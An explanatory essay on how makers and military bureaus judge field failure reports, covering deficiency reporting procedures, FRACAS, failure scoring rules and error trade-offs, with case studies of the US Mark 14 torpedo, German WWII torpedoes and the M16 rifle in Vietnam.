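# How organisations respond to field failure reports on complex systems

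## What a field failure report is and how it is handled

A field failure report is a statement by someone using a system in real conditions that it did not work as it should. This person, the operator, may be a submarine captain, a hospital physicist, a driver or the user of an AI tool. The report goes to the maker or to officials between the operator and the maker. The maker is the body that designs the system and answers for it, such as a company or a military technical bureau. Someone then has to decide whether design, manufacture, maintenance, use or circumstances caused the failure. This judgement is called the attribution, and most disputes over field failures are about it.

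Makers often attribute failures to the operator, sometimes wrongly and for a long time. American submarine crews in the Second World War reported that their Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep and failed to explode, and the naval bureau that had designed it blamed the crews for months before tests showed that the crews were right. But operators also skip steps in the manual, plug things in backwards and misremember what they saw. An organisation cannot tell at first whether a report describes a real fault in the system, so larger organisations have procedures for finding out.

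### From symptom to closed file

Suppose an army unit receives a new radio that cuts out when the vehicle's engine is running hard. In the US armed forces, the unit would report the fault under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Product Quality Deficiency Reporting* (2025), the procedure for new or newly reworked equipment that proves defective after the government has accepted it.

The crew notices the fault. Their evidence is what they saw and heard, plus the radio itself, which they must set aside as an exhibit. The unit should not repair the radio for 30 days, which is a burden if it is short of radios. If the mission requires an earlier repair, someone must first preserve the evidence in photographs or test reports.

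A second office, the originating point, turns the crew's account into a formal report. It checks the details and sends inaccurate reports back. If the unit cannot supply the shipping document, the packaging label or photographs, officials may close the file without investigating, even when the report is true. Other reports never reach the system. The audit office of the US Congress, GAO (2001), found that when deficiency data are missing, managers lose chances to take corrective action with parts and suppliers.

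The originating point also sorts the report by urgency. It must submit Category I reports within 24 hours of discovery and Category II reports within three days. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLAD 4155.2* reserves Category I for critical defects, such as those that may cause death, injury or the loss of a weapon system. Because the cause is not yet known, the originating point chooses the category by how serious the consequences appear. A screening point then reviews the report and can change its category, or close it as invalid as long as it tells the originating point why.

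The procedure does not cover equipment that fails because of improper operation, inadequate maintenance or normal wear. This seems reasonable for a supplier quality system, since a supplier is not responsible for a radio that somebody dropped. The rule is awkward to apply at this stage, though, because an official has to form a view on whether the crew caused the failure before anyone has opened the radio.

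If the report is accepted, an action point leads the investigation. It can warn other services that hold the same radio, and it can bring in a support point to deal with the contractor. When the radio goes to the contractor, the unit marks the package so that nobody opens it without a government representative present. The contractor investigates at the support point's request and supplies much of the technical evidence, while the support point separately examines the government's own records and decides whether the contractor's answer deals with the root cause.

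At the bench, engineers try to make the radio cut out again. If they can, they look for the cause. Otherwise the result is "no fault found", which means that inspection or test did not reproduce the reported failure. The radio may be sound, or the bench may have lacked whatever triggered the fault, which in this case might be the engine.

The Defense Logistics Agency tells investigators to use all available methods to find the cause before closing a report, and not to close one prematurely because time has run out. Before closure, they should also correct the defect and identify what will stop it recurring. Some commercial contracts are an exception, because the contractor may owe only a repair, replacement or refund. The action point then does not investigate, so the cause of the failure remains unknown.

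Outside the military, the chain is usually shorter. A company's support desk takes the complaint, its engineers test the product and its managers decide what to do, so one organisation fills every role after the operator's.

### FRACAS

Much of this is based on an engineering procedure called the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. The US Navy issued a standard for it in 1985, and the Department of Defense handbook *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995) later replaced that standard. Engineers call FRACAS a closed loop because what they learn from a failure has to reach the people who can change the product, and somebody has to check that the change worked.

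The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a handbook on electronic reliability, divides the response to a failure into fourteen steps. Someone observes a failure and records where and when it happened, the part, serial and model numbers, the symptoms, the observer's name and all significant conditions at the time. Engineers confirm that the failure is real, trace it to the smallest replaceable part and substitute a part they know is good to see whether the failure stops. They then retest the suspect part, because swapping parts can fix a loose connection even when the original part was sound. Next they analyse the part to find the physical mechanism, search past records for similar failures and settle on a root cause. A team from several disciplines chooses a remedy. Engineers apply it to the original test unit and test again, and they add it to the delivered products only after it has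 proved effective.

The step that matters most to the operator is the one that confirms the failure. An operator's account can start the process, but according to the Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992), the report cannot go further until someone has verified the failure, either by repeating it on the same item or by finding physical evidence such as leaked fluid, damaged hardware or a reading from the equipment's built-in test.

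If engineers cannot find a remedy, they may still close the report, provided the quality engineer and the project engineer consent and their managers agree. This decision depends mainly on how thorough the investigation was. The procedure should also let engineers reopen the report if the failure recurs.

A limit of FRACAS is that it works best in the factory, away from the operator. As the Department of Defense's reliability handbook describes it, contractors must apply it to failures that occur before the government accepts the hardware, while the item is still in the plant with instruments and the people who built it. The same handbook ranks field data among the less reliable sources because they are usually incomplete. The services set up their collection systems to manage maintenance, and nobody can assess field reliability from those systems alone.

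### What it takes to charge a failure to the operator

When engineers close a FRACAS report, they classify the failure as relevant or nonrelevant, and as chargeable or nonchargeable. Under the Department of Defense's *Failure Classification for Reliability Testing* (1978), only relevant failures count when calculating reliability or deciding whether to accept the equipment, so a failure that engineers exclude because they attribute it to the crew does not affect the equipment's calculated reliability.

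The Reliability Analysis Center describes no special standard of proof for that step. A suspected operator error goes through the same verification and root-cause analysis as a cracked solder joint. The closest thing to one is in PTC's *failure classification definitions*, a help page from a software company that sells tools for this work. It defines a nonrelevant failure as one that someone has *verified* as having been caused by a condition outside normal operational use. Under that wording, neither suspicion nor the absence of another explanation is enough.

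Scoring rules for particular weapons are blunter. An Army cannon specification, the Department of Defense's *Failure scoring Procedure*, gives the scorer a series of yes-or-no questions. The third is whether the malfunction resulted from not following the operating or maintenance procedures in the manuals. If it did, the scorer does not charge a failure. The scorer considers whether the malfunction could have caused a catastrophic hazard only at the eighth question, so a dangerous malfunction caused by not following the manual is excluded before anyone assesses the danger. No question covers whether the manual was clear, or whether a competent crew under fire could have followed it.

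A "use error" is an action or omission by the operator that leads to a result the maker did not intend, regardless of whose fault it was. A crew that turns a knob the wrong way has made a use error whether they were careless or the knob turns the opposite way from every other knob in the vehicle.

It also matters who does the scoring. The Department of Defense's *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria*, which puts improper operation in a class called "no-test", states that hard rules cannot cover every incident and that some need judgement. In British practice, the customer chairs the committee that assigns causes. SARS's *Data Classification*, a chapter of a manual for defence projects, gives this role to a member of the Ministry of Defence's project team and lists human error as one of seven possible causes. The manual also recommends keeping a list of past codings so that the committee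 can quickly give similar failures the same code. But if the committee wrongly blames one crew, the list makes it easy to blame the next crew as well.

### Why the cause is hard to find

Even an honest investigator with plenty of time can fail to find the cause, and the more complex the system, the more ways the investigation can fail.

Many faults are intermittent. *Failure Review Board Guidance Document* (Hecht, 2011), which engineers from the main American space contractors helped to write, calls a failure "unverified" when investigators cannot attribute it to either the item under test or the test equipment. Such a failure typically happens once and does not repeat. The guidance also warns against changing the set-up before anyone has collected the data, for example by switching the power off and on, rebooting the software, moving the item or handling the cables. Most operators try these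 things first because they need the system to work, so the state that produced the failure has often gone by the time the report is written.

Faults can also hide one another. A torpedo that runs beneath its target doesn't test its contact exploder. If the exploder is also faulty, engineers who fix the depth will then see a run of duds, which looks like a new problem or like proof that the crews were at fault all along. The swap test in FRACAS is also weak when two parts are bad, because replacing either one alone leaves the symptom in place and so seems to clear the part that was removed.

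Test conditions also differ from field conditions. The radio fails in a hot, shaking vehicle with the engine loading the power supply, and the engineer tests it on a quiet bench. The operator reports a symptom ("it cut out"), but the engineer needs to know the mechanism, which the crew can't see from the vehicle. Hecht distinguishes the direct cause of a failure, such as a bad solder joint, from the root cause behind it, and notes that some investigations go through several layers of direct cause before they reach the root.

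Unusually, space engineers give unverified failures more scrutiny, because the fault may come back after launch, when nobody can repair it. If they cannot find the cause, they may replace every part that could have produced the failure. This is affordable for a single satellite but much harder to justify for a hundred thousand cars.

### The two mistakes

A manufacturer that receives a field failure report can err by dismissing a real defect or by pursuing a false one. Reliability testing formalises the same two errors. The Reliability Analysis Center defines consumer's risk, β, as the probability of accepting equipment whose true mean time between failures is unacceptable to the buyer. Producer's risk, α, is the probability of rejecting equipment whose true mean time between failures is good enough.

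For a test of fixed length, lowering α raises β. Suppose an average of 200 hours between failures is acceptable and 100 hours is not, and failures arrive at random at a constant rate. If testers run the equipment for 500 hours and reject it after more than three failures, they will reject good equipment about 24% of the time (α) and accept bad equipment about 27% of the time (β). Raising the limit to five failures lowers α to 4% but raises β to 62%. Lowering both requires more testing. With 2,000 hours and a limit of 14 failures, α is about 8% and β about 10%.

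Likewise, a maker that simply demands more evidence before accepting a field report will investigate fewer false alarms but miss more defects. Better records, preserved physical evidence and tests under realistic conditions can reduce both mistakes, but they cost money. The maker pays for a needless investigation, while the operator is left with faulty equipment when a defect is missed.

How sceptical a maker should be of a report depends partly on the base rate, the share of reports of a given kind that turn out to come from a real defect. If nearly every complaint about a certain radio has turned out to be a flat battery, the next one probably will too. But makers work out base rates from their own closed files, where a real defect that they wrongly dismissed is recorded as a false report.

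### Four explanations

There are several possible explanations for why organisations so often blame the operator. One is that they are protecting themselves, because admitting a defect threatens budgets, reputations and careers. Another is that doubting operators is usually reasonable, because most reports do not come from a real defect. A third is that different people hold the warnings and nobody puts them together. The last is that "user error" is often a design fault, so investigators can be right that the operator did the wrong thing and still miss the underlying cause.

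These views differ on three questions. The first is how often operators are right. Doubting them is justified only if they are seldom right, at least for the kind of report in question. The second is what changes a maker's mind. If the problem is that warnings are scattered, collecting them in one place should be enough, but a maker that is protecting itself may ignore even a full file until someone outside forces it to act. The third is whether the maker should judge the reports at all, since it usually knows the system best and has the most to lose from the outcome.

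## The Mark 14 torpedo: a case followed from start to finish

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its submarines relied mainly on the Mark 14 torpedo. It weighed about a ton and a half and could carry a quarter of a ton of explosive 4,500 yards at 46 knots. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance made the torpedo, and the bureau's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed and tested it.

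Besides running too deep, the Mark 14 had a magnetic exploder that often went off too early and a contact exploder that often failed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. The last repairs reached crews almost 22 months into the war.

### Testing before the war

A Mark 14 cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to a technical history from the Naval Submarine League. The Navy had little money in the 1930s and wanted its test torpedoes back. For practice shots, crews replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so the torpedo floated. They also set the torpedo to pass under the target ship, to avoid damaging either. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), a paper from the Navy's history office, reports that the Navy fired no production torpedoes at a real target before the war. Testers counted a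 shot as a success if the torpedo passed beneath the ship, and nobody measured how far beneath.

The Mark 6 exploder could fire on contact or when it sensed the magnetic field of a steel hull. The Bureau wanted the magnetic feature because an explosion beneath a ship can break its keel. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Newport staff fired two older torpedoes fitted with the experimental device in May 1926. One ran under an old submarine without exploding, and the other sank it. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* treats this trial fairly leniently, noting that the Bureau later required the same 50% success rate of another new fuze before production. But two shots are weak evidence, since an exploder that worked one time in ten would still succeed at least once in two attempts 19% of the time. The Bureau's official history, reproduced as ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, acknowledges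 that no further destructive test of the magnetic exploder took place before the war.

The Bureau had received warnings about its torpedoes. In 1938, half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their heads after hitting the bottom in 90 feet of water. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud. In 1939, Newport itself reported unexplained premature explosions. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The corrections the Bureau ordered were inadequate.

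### The first patrols

On 24 December 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing, although Cox describes the set-up for the last four shots as textbook perfect. During this patrol its captain, Jacobs, ordered his crew to disconnect the magnetic part of the exploder, which got him into considerable trouble. Disconnecting it could not have fixed deep running, because a torpedo that passed under a hull then had nothing to set it off. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, counts 45 attacks in the first weeks of the defence of Luzon, in the Philippines. The submarines fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships.

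In late January 1942, the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor under a torpedo expert, Lieutenant Commander Walker. The team concluded that the crews maintained their torpedoes badly and that some captains were not aggressive enough. A submarine staff officer who was there recalled that Walker, while checking the crews' preparations, turned a torpedo's gyroscope the wrong way round, which could have sent it off course, and had to be corrected. According to the officer, Walker found no fault in the crews' procedures but still blamed them in his report. The officer was hardly neutral, but the team seems to have reached its conclusions without firing a torpedo.

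The Bureau already had some reason for doubt. In October 1941, Newport had run tests that suggested the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands.

Rear Admiral Robert English, at Pearl Harbor, sided with the Bureau in blaming the crews. As a result, the Navy relieved a number of captains of command for supposed incompetence or lack of aggression, though Cox thinks that some of them deserved it. Others, discouraged by their failures, asked to be relieved.

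### Running too deep

A torpedo holds its depth by measuring water pressure. When the torpedo is moving, the pressure at the sensor depends on the flow of water past it as well as on depth. The Mark 14's sensor was near the tail, where the flow lowered the pressure. The depth gear therefore responded as if the torpedo were too shallow and steered it down.

This effect grows with the square of the speed. The Naval Submarine League gives the extra pressure at the nose as equivalent to 88 feet of seawater at 45 knots, which makes it a little over 90 feet at the Mark 14's 46 knots. A tail sensor that read low by a tenth of that would make the torpedo run about nine feet too deep.

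Newport checked the depth with a recorder that, like the torpedo's depth gear, inferred depth from pressure. The recorder was in the test head, at a point where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount as at the depth gear, so both gave nearly the same wrong depth. Checking the recorder in a tank did not reveal the error, which appeared only when the torpedo moved. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which gave a direct measure of depth. But nets hang unevenly in a current, and when the net measurements disagreed with the recorder, the Bureau discounted the net measurements.

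A heavier warhead made the problem worse. The Bureau had increased the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds without adding matching weight to the exercise heads, so the torpedoes that crews fired in combat were heavier in the nose than those Newport tested.

The Bureau accepted part of the problem fairly early. New tests in February and March 1942 confirmed that the torpedo ran four feet too deep, and the Bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, told the Pacific Fleet's submarine commander on 30 March. The other submarine commands heard a month later. The Bureau blamed the heavier warhead, which was only one of the causes, and crews who corrected for four feet still fired under their targets.

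Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood took command of the submarines in Western Australia in May 1942. On 20 June, his men began firing torpedoes from the submarine *Skipjack* through a fishing net near Albany. HistoryNet describes three shots. The first, set to run at 10 feet and fired from about 900 yards, cut the net at 25 feet. The next day, two more cut it 8 and 11 feet deeper than their settings. On average, the three torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep.

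The Bureau objected that Lockwood's men had not trimmed the torpedoes properly, meaning that their weight was wrongly distributed. This was worth checking, because a heavy nose makes a torpedo run deep. According to HistoryNet, Lockwood's men matched the exercise head to the weight of the warhead from the start. *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, written by a former commander of the US submarine force and published by the Council of American Ambassadors, says they did so only after the Bureau objected, when Lockwood repeated the firings. The objection fails in both accounts, because the torpedoes still ran deep with a correctly weighted head.

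Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then wrote to the Bureau directing it to correct the fault. Newport tested again, and on 1 August 1942 the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran ten feet too deep. Crews could then set it shallower, and correction kits followed late in the year. Submarines had already used more than 800 torpedoes in combat, about a year's production, by the time Lockwood fired three into a net and showed that the Bureau's figure was wrong.

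### Exploding too early

Deep running had hidden the fault in the magnetic exploder. Early in 1942, the Bureau had suggested setting torpedoes to run ten feet below the enemy's keel. Because of the still-unknown depth error, they ran about twenty feet below it, often too far for the exploder to respond. Once crews corrected the depth, torpedoes approached ships from the side and entered their magnetic fields before reaching the hull, and some exploded fifty feet short. At the shallower settings, waves could also set off the exploder.

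The exploder's performance also depended on latitude. It responded to changes in the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field, and it worked best where the field as a whole points steeply downwards, as it does at Newport. Near the equator the field is almost level, so a ship disturbs it in a different pattern. The British and German navies had the same difficulty with their own magnetic exploders.

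A premature explosion was easy to mistake for a hit because it threw up a column of water in line with the target. Captains estimated that about 10% of shots exploded prematurely, while the Bureau, working from their combat reports, estimated no more than 2%. The Bureau's figure was probably too low, since captains who mistook a premature explosion for a hit would have reported a hit. Commanders also made the reports less accurate by refusing requests to disconnect the magnetic exploder, because some captains did it anyway and then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had fired so many torpedoes.

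The Bureau tried to fix the exploder. It blamed the generator's brushes and told Newport to redesign the device around a battery. It also suggested increasing the arming distance from 450 to 700 yards and issued instructions for different latitudes. By then the submarine commanders wanted a simple exploder that worked. On 9 April 1943, the *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. According to Cox, seven would have hit if they had not exploded early, and the attack only lightly damaged one carrier.

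Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor to command the Pacific Fleet's submarines, took the dispute to Washington. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* describes a furious Blandy wondering aloud whether discrediting the Bureau was part of Lockwood's mission. Lockwood returned with a promise of further study. He then used his captains' reports to ask Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, for permission to switch off the magnetic exploder. He also had evidence from decoded Japanese radio messages that described premature explosions, which was particularly useful because the Japanese had no stake in the quarrel between the submariners and the Bureau. Nimitz gave the order on 24 June 1943. The Bureau's history puts it a month later, but the Navy's history office and the Naval Submarine League both give June.

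The order did not apply to the South-West Pacific command in Australia, where Rear Admiral Ralph Christie had replaced Lockwood. Christie had worked on the magnetic exploder at Newport as a young officer, and he forbade his crews to tamper with it. Their torpedoes continued to explode prematurely. He relented in December 1943 according to the Naval Submarine League, or in March 1944 according to the Council of American Ambassadors, so his submarines used the exploder for six to nine months longer than Lockwood's.

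The two commands belonged to the same navy and used the same torpedo, so the difference came largely from the men in charge. Local conditions do not explain Christie's decision, because even the official history, which defends his motives, considers the Southern Hemisphere a poor place for the magnetic exploder. Christie was dissatisfied with the device, but he feared that if every command switched it off, nobody would use it again during the war. He was right, as American submarines did not return to magnetic exploders before the war ended, even though the Bureau produced improved versions. But his decision sent crews to sea with a device that could give away their position before it damaged the enemy.

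### Failing to explode

With the magnetic exploder switched off, the torpedo relied on its contact exploder. Crews had complained of duds almost since the start of the war, but duds had been hard to tell apart from misses and torpedoes that ran too deep.

On 24 July 1943, the *Tinosa* attacked a very large Japanese tanker and stopped it with the first two salvoes. The captain, Lieutenant Commander Lawrence Daspit, then fired repeatedly at the motionless target, moving from one side to the other. In all he fired 15 torpedoes, of which Defense Media Network counts 11 as duds. He saved his last torpedo and took it back to Pearl Harbor.

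This was far better evidence than most patrol reports. The target was not moving, so Daspit could not have misjudged its speed. His sound operator heard torpedoes strike the hull, and he fired most of the later shots one at a time, so the crew could follow each one. Staff at the base examined the remaining torpedo and found it in good condition, which made bad maintenance an unlikely explanation. Within a month, the *Haddock* damaged another tanker with two hits and then fired 11 more torpedoes at it without an explosion.

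Lockwood ordered his men to fire live torpedoes at underwater cliffs on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. Matthews dates the test to 31 August and says that the first two torpedoes exploded and the third did not. A diver attached a line to the unexploded warhead so that the crew could recover it and take it apart. The exploder had released its firing pin, but the pin had not struck the primer hard enough to set it off.

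In the next, cheaper test, technicians filled warheads with concrete, fitted real exploders and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. (The official history gives the height as 900 feet, probably a misprint.) Seven of the first ten exploders failed. When the technicians tilted the plate so that the warhead struck a glancing blow, the exploders worked every time.

The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. In a square hit, the sudden stop pressed the pin against its guides and sometimes bent them, so the pin moved too slowly or missed the primer. The same mechanism had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots the forces in a square hit were almost twice as large. A perfectly lined-up shot was therefore more likely to be a dud than one that struck at an angle.

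The Pearl Harbor workshops made lighter pins, which pressed less hard against the guides. On 30 September 1943, the *Barb* sailed with 20 torpedoes fitted with them, and by mid-October there were enough for every boat. The Bureau had also tested torpedoes by firing them at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay, and it reached the same diagnosis. It preferred a stronger spring but adopted the lighter pin as well. The Naval Submarine League says the submariners overstated their role in later claims that they had solved everything without Newport or Washington.

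### The Bureau's side

The official history attributes the Bureau's reluctance to believe the fleet to misplaced confidence in its own work, not to any attempt to cover up past mistakes. This is the Bureau's account of itself, so it deserves some suspicion. But the history concedes a great deal, and it prints Blandy's angry letter to Newport, in which he calls the lack of testing a discredit to both the station and the Bureau. Blandy ordered that no torpedo device become standard again until someone had tested it in conditions as close to battle as possible.

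The Navy was short of money and torpedoes. Its entire budget averaged less than $350 million a year between 1923 and 1934, and in 1942 torpedoes were so scarce that some submarines sailed with older models or with torpedoes meant for destroyers. These shortages largely explain why pre-war testing was so limited, but they are a weaker excuse once the war had begun and crews were firing torpedoes by the hundred.

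Secrecy also did damage. The Bureau hid the magnetic exploder from the fleet until the summer of 1941, supplying a dummy instead, and at first let only captains and torpedo officers know how the real one worked. Crews could not criticise the exploder before they had seen it, and later had to maintain it while barely understanding it. Britain, Germany and Italy already had their own magnetic exploders. The Bureau could also have worked with outsiders while keeping the project secret, as it did when it brought in companies for a comparably secret project on naval gunfire control.

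The Bureau's best defence is that the evidence was contradictory. In mid-1943, Lockwood's own command reported only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains claimed hits with over 60% of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment in the same theatre managed less than 10%. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's course or see what had happened. The Council of American Ambassadors article, which is very critical of the Bureau, accepts that crews generally caused the less common failures, such as torpedoes that circled or did not start.

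Captains also overestimated their successes. They claimed 211 ships in 1942, but after the war Japanese records supported only 109. Bureau officers therefore had good reason to be wary of captains' accounts, but less reason to conclude that the torpedo was sound. Large differences between captains show that skill mattered, but the torpedo could still have had a defect that affected everyone.

*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a study from Montana State University, goes further and argues that the Bureau's denial was inevitable given how people construct technical knowledge. The German navy's experience is a rough test of this claim, because its torpedoes had very similar faults and it went to war two years before the US Navy.

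### The German navy's torpedoes

In September 1939, the German submarine U-39 fired three magnetic torpedoes at the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*. All three exploded early, and British destroyers sank the submarine. In October, U-56 hit the battleship *Nelson* with torpedoes that did not explode. Even Germany's most famous submarine attack of the war, on the battleship *Royal Oak* at its anchorage in Scapa Flow, involved several failures. Wright (2010) argues in *Wolves Without Teeth* that most of the torpedoes in the first salvo must have been duds, since in a confined harbour a torpedo that missed would have exploded on the shore. The failures were in the boat's log, but were left out of the story told during the celebrations.

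The German torpedo authorities began much as the American Bureau did. According to the writer Thomas Sanger, they asked whether captains were estimating their targets correctly. During the invasion of Norway in April 1940, Günther Prien of U-47 fired eight torpedoes at anchored transports without success. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the submarine commander, considered Prien his best captain and concluded that the torpedoes were at fault. Dönitz's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1940) records that on 16 April he telephoned the head of the navy for help and summoned the director of the Torpedo Inspectorate, the office responsible for the weapon. The director came the next day and reported on 19 April that trial torpedoes had run up to 2.7 metres too deep. Dönitz withdrew his boats from the worst-affected waters.

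Dönitz was slower to abandon magnetic firing because the contact exploder was failing too. His log for late May shows that, after another bad report on 22 May, he ordered boats at sea to use contact firing only. He delayed boats that were about to sail by a few days so that they could receive modified contact exploders.

The table measures the delays from the start of each navy's war.

| Step | United States | Germany |
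|---|---|---|
| Technical authority confirms the full depth error | 8 months | 7½ months |
| Command stops using the magnetic exploder | 18 months in the Pacific Fleet, 24 to 27 in the South-West Pacific | 9 months |
| Boats begin to receive modified contact exploders | 22 months | 9 months |
| Navy finds the main cause of deep running | about 12 months | 29 months |

The German navy changed its exploders much faster than the American navy did, which suggests that the American delay did not have to be so long. This was partly because one man commanded all the German submarines and believed his captains. But the Germans were hardly faster than the Americans at confirming the depth error, and they took more than twice as long to explain it.

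Dönitz may also have believed his captains too readily. In February 1942, Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, ordered a correction to the war log. The correction attributed the poor results off Norway mainly to misses with known explanations, which made up 41.8%, and found no marked rise in torpedo failures over earlier months. Nedelchev's *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis* still puts torpedo failures at 30 to 35% of attacks in that campaign. As in the Pacific, both missed shots and defective torpedoes contributed to the poor results.

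After a commission reported in July 1940, courts martial convicted German officials who had supplied an exploder without proper trials. The main cause of deep running remained unknown until 30 January 1942, when the crew of U-94 opened their torpedoes in the mid-Atlantic. The depth gear compared sea pressure with the pressure in a sealed air chamber, but some of these chambers leaked. During long periods underwater, air pressure rose inside the submarine and air seeped into the leaking chambers, which made the torpedoes run deep. When the German navy checked the boats in port, half of the torpedoes had the same problem.

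## The view that organisations blame users to protect themselves

Admiral Christie's loyalty to an exploder he had helped to develop fits the self-protection view. Its proponents argue that whoever judges a field failure report often has something to lose if the operator is right, such as a promotion, a contract, a lawsuit or a string of past convictions, and that blaming the operator avoids that loss, at least at first.

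The view doesn't require anyone to lie. An engineer may repeat a test that the design fails, but accept the first result if it passes. A manager cutting a ten-page report to one page may leave out doubts about a product the company has already sold. If enough people make choices like these, the head of the organisation can truthfully say they have seen no evidence of a defect.

The incentive is simple enough to write down. Suppose that admitting a defect costs a maker A, in recalls, compensation and lost orders. If the maker denies it, there is a probability q that someone outside proves it anyway, and the maker then pays a larger sum, D. A maker that looks only at its own costs will deny the defect whenever

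qD < A.

If admitting a fault would cost the maker £10 million and being exposed after denying it would cost £50 million, denial is cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. The operators' losses count only if a court or regulator makes the maker pay for them. Any company that faces lawsuits, including an AI company whose user has come to harm, has some reason to do this calculation.

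Delay strengthens the incentive to deny a defect. Each operator whom the maker wrongly blames adds to the compensation, which the maker pays for certain if it admits the defect but only with probability q if it does not. So an organisation that could have afforded to admit a defect in the first month may feel that it can't in the fifth year. The people in charge may also expect to have left by the time anyone proves the defect.

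### The M16 rifle in Vietnam

The US Army sent the M16, a light automatic rifle, to Vietnam in large numbers from the mid-1960s. Eugene Stoner had designed it as the AR-15, and Colt manufactured it. Soldiers and Marines soon reported that it jammed in combat.

In the worst kind of jam, the fired cartridge case stuck in the chamber, the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge, and the soldier had to push it out with a cleaning rod from the other end of the barrel. Many soldiers had no rod. The Army had supplied too few cleaning kits and too little training, and some men had heard that the new rifle hardly needed cleaning.

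The Army had also changed the powder. Stoner's rifle worked with a Du Pont powder made of extruded grains. In 1964, according to TIME's *Defense*, the Army learned that Du Pont could not mass-produce it within the rifle's specifications, and Olin Mathieson then supplied most of the ammunition with ball powder instead. Ball powder drove the bullet at the required speed but raised the rate of automatic fire from about 850 shots a minute to 1,000 and left a dirty residue. The residue made cases more likely to stick in the chamber, and so did the faster cycle, which gave the hot case less time to shrink away from the chamber wall before the rifle tried to pull it out.

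The chamber was bare steel, which rusts and pits in a wet climate, and cartridge cases stick to a pitted surface. Chromium plating prevents this. USATECOM's *Product Improvement Test of Submachine Gun*, an Army trial of a short version of the rifle, found that weapons with chromed chambers had less trouble extracting cases. Both models in the trial also fouled more heavily with ball powder than with the alternative. The short version had a different buffer and muzzle, so these results apply only roughly to the standard rifle, but they are consistent with the complaints.

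A poorly cleaned rifle was more likely to jam. But even when a soldier followed every instruction, the rifle fired too fast, fouled too quickly and had a chamber that corroded.

### "Lack of cleaning"

The US Army blamed soldiers for M16 malfunctions in Vietnam. In January 1966, its logistics command there reported that an investigation had found no ruptured cartridge cases, and that cases were sticking in the chamber because the men did not clean their rifles. The Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel, Appendix 4* (1968) recounts this history and also shows that little had been done to rule out the ammunition as a cause.

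In October 1964, Frankford Arsenal, the Army's ammunition laboratory, identified cartridge case hardness as a significant factor. A case that is too hard or too soft seals the chamber badly. The Army controlled hardness for its older 7.62 mm cartridge but not for the M16's, and a joint committee of the services discussed the matter several times without acting. In May 1966, the project manager for rifles saw no need for such controls and suspected that water in the barrel explained the reports of ruptured cases.

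In mid-1967, Marines in Vietnam and an Army test unit in California both had trouble extracting cases made by the Federal Cartridge Company. Frankford examined the cases and found their walls softer than in earlier batches. Federal could not explain the change but agreed to restore the earlier hardness from October. Frankford kept testing Federal's cartridges and found no more soft cases.

The project manager does not appear to have been hiding a defect. In the same letter of May 1966, he pointed out that nothing obliged manufacturers to keep up their voluntary controls, and he asked for recommendations on minimum requirements. Frankford had also just simulated extreme conditions and found nothing wrong with the cases. But in July 1967, after Marines had been complaining about stuck cases for months, he still wrote that the Army should avoid unnecessary controls on ammunition producers.

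The Army might have suspected the ammunition sooner. According to the US Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), its 1903 Springfield rifle had fouled barrels until a change in the metal of the bullet jackets fixed the problem.

### Congress and the Army investigate

Soldiers wrote to their families and congressmen. In May 1967 Representative James Howard made public a Marine's letter that described dead men lying beside rifles they had been trying to unjam. That month a House subcommittee under Richard Ichord began hearings. The House Armed Services Committee published the subcommittee's findings on 19 October as the *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967).

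The subcommittee named ball powder as the main cause of the malfunctions and found that test data had not justified the change to it. It also suggested that the Army's long, close relationship with Olin, its only supplier of ball powder, might have influenced the choice. In a passage reproduced in *The AR-15 … the M-16*, the subcommittee wrote that Army officials' failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

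The best evidence for self-protection comes from the factory acceptance tests. Many rifles fired faster than permitted with ball powder, so the Army let Colt use the original powder in the tests. The rifles passed, and the Army then sent them to soldiers who had ball powder. Someone therefore knew that the powder affected the rifle while the official advice was still to clean it more often. It is less clear that the people who gave that advice had seen the factory tests.

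After what TIME calls repeated denials, the Pentagon admitted that poor maintenance did not cause all of the M16's jams. The Army had already begun fitting a new buffer that slowed the rate of fire, and new rifles had chromed chambers. With the buffer, a test rifle firing ball powder jammed about once every 4,000 shots, while the Army's standard allowed one jam in 1,001.

Even at the rate that standard permits, a soldier who fires 200 rounds in a battle has an 18% chance of at least one jam, assuming jams occur at random. At the rate with the new buffer, the chance is 5%. Both rates are for tests, and a rifle is harder to keep clean in a rice field than on a test range. Hadzima, who reproduces part of the hearings on a personal web page, writes that the malfunctions continued after the new buffer was introduced and that soldiers were again told it was their fault. He gives no figures, so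 this is weak evidence.

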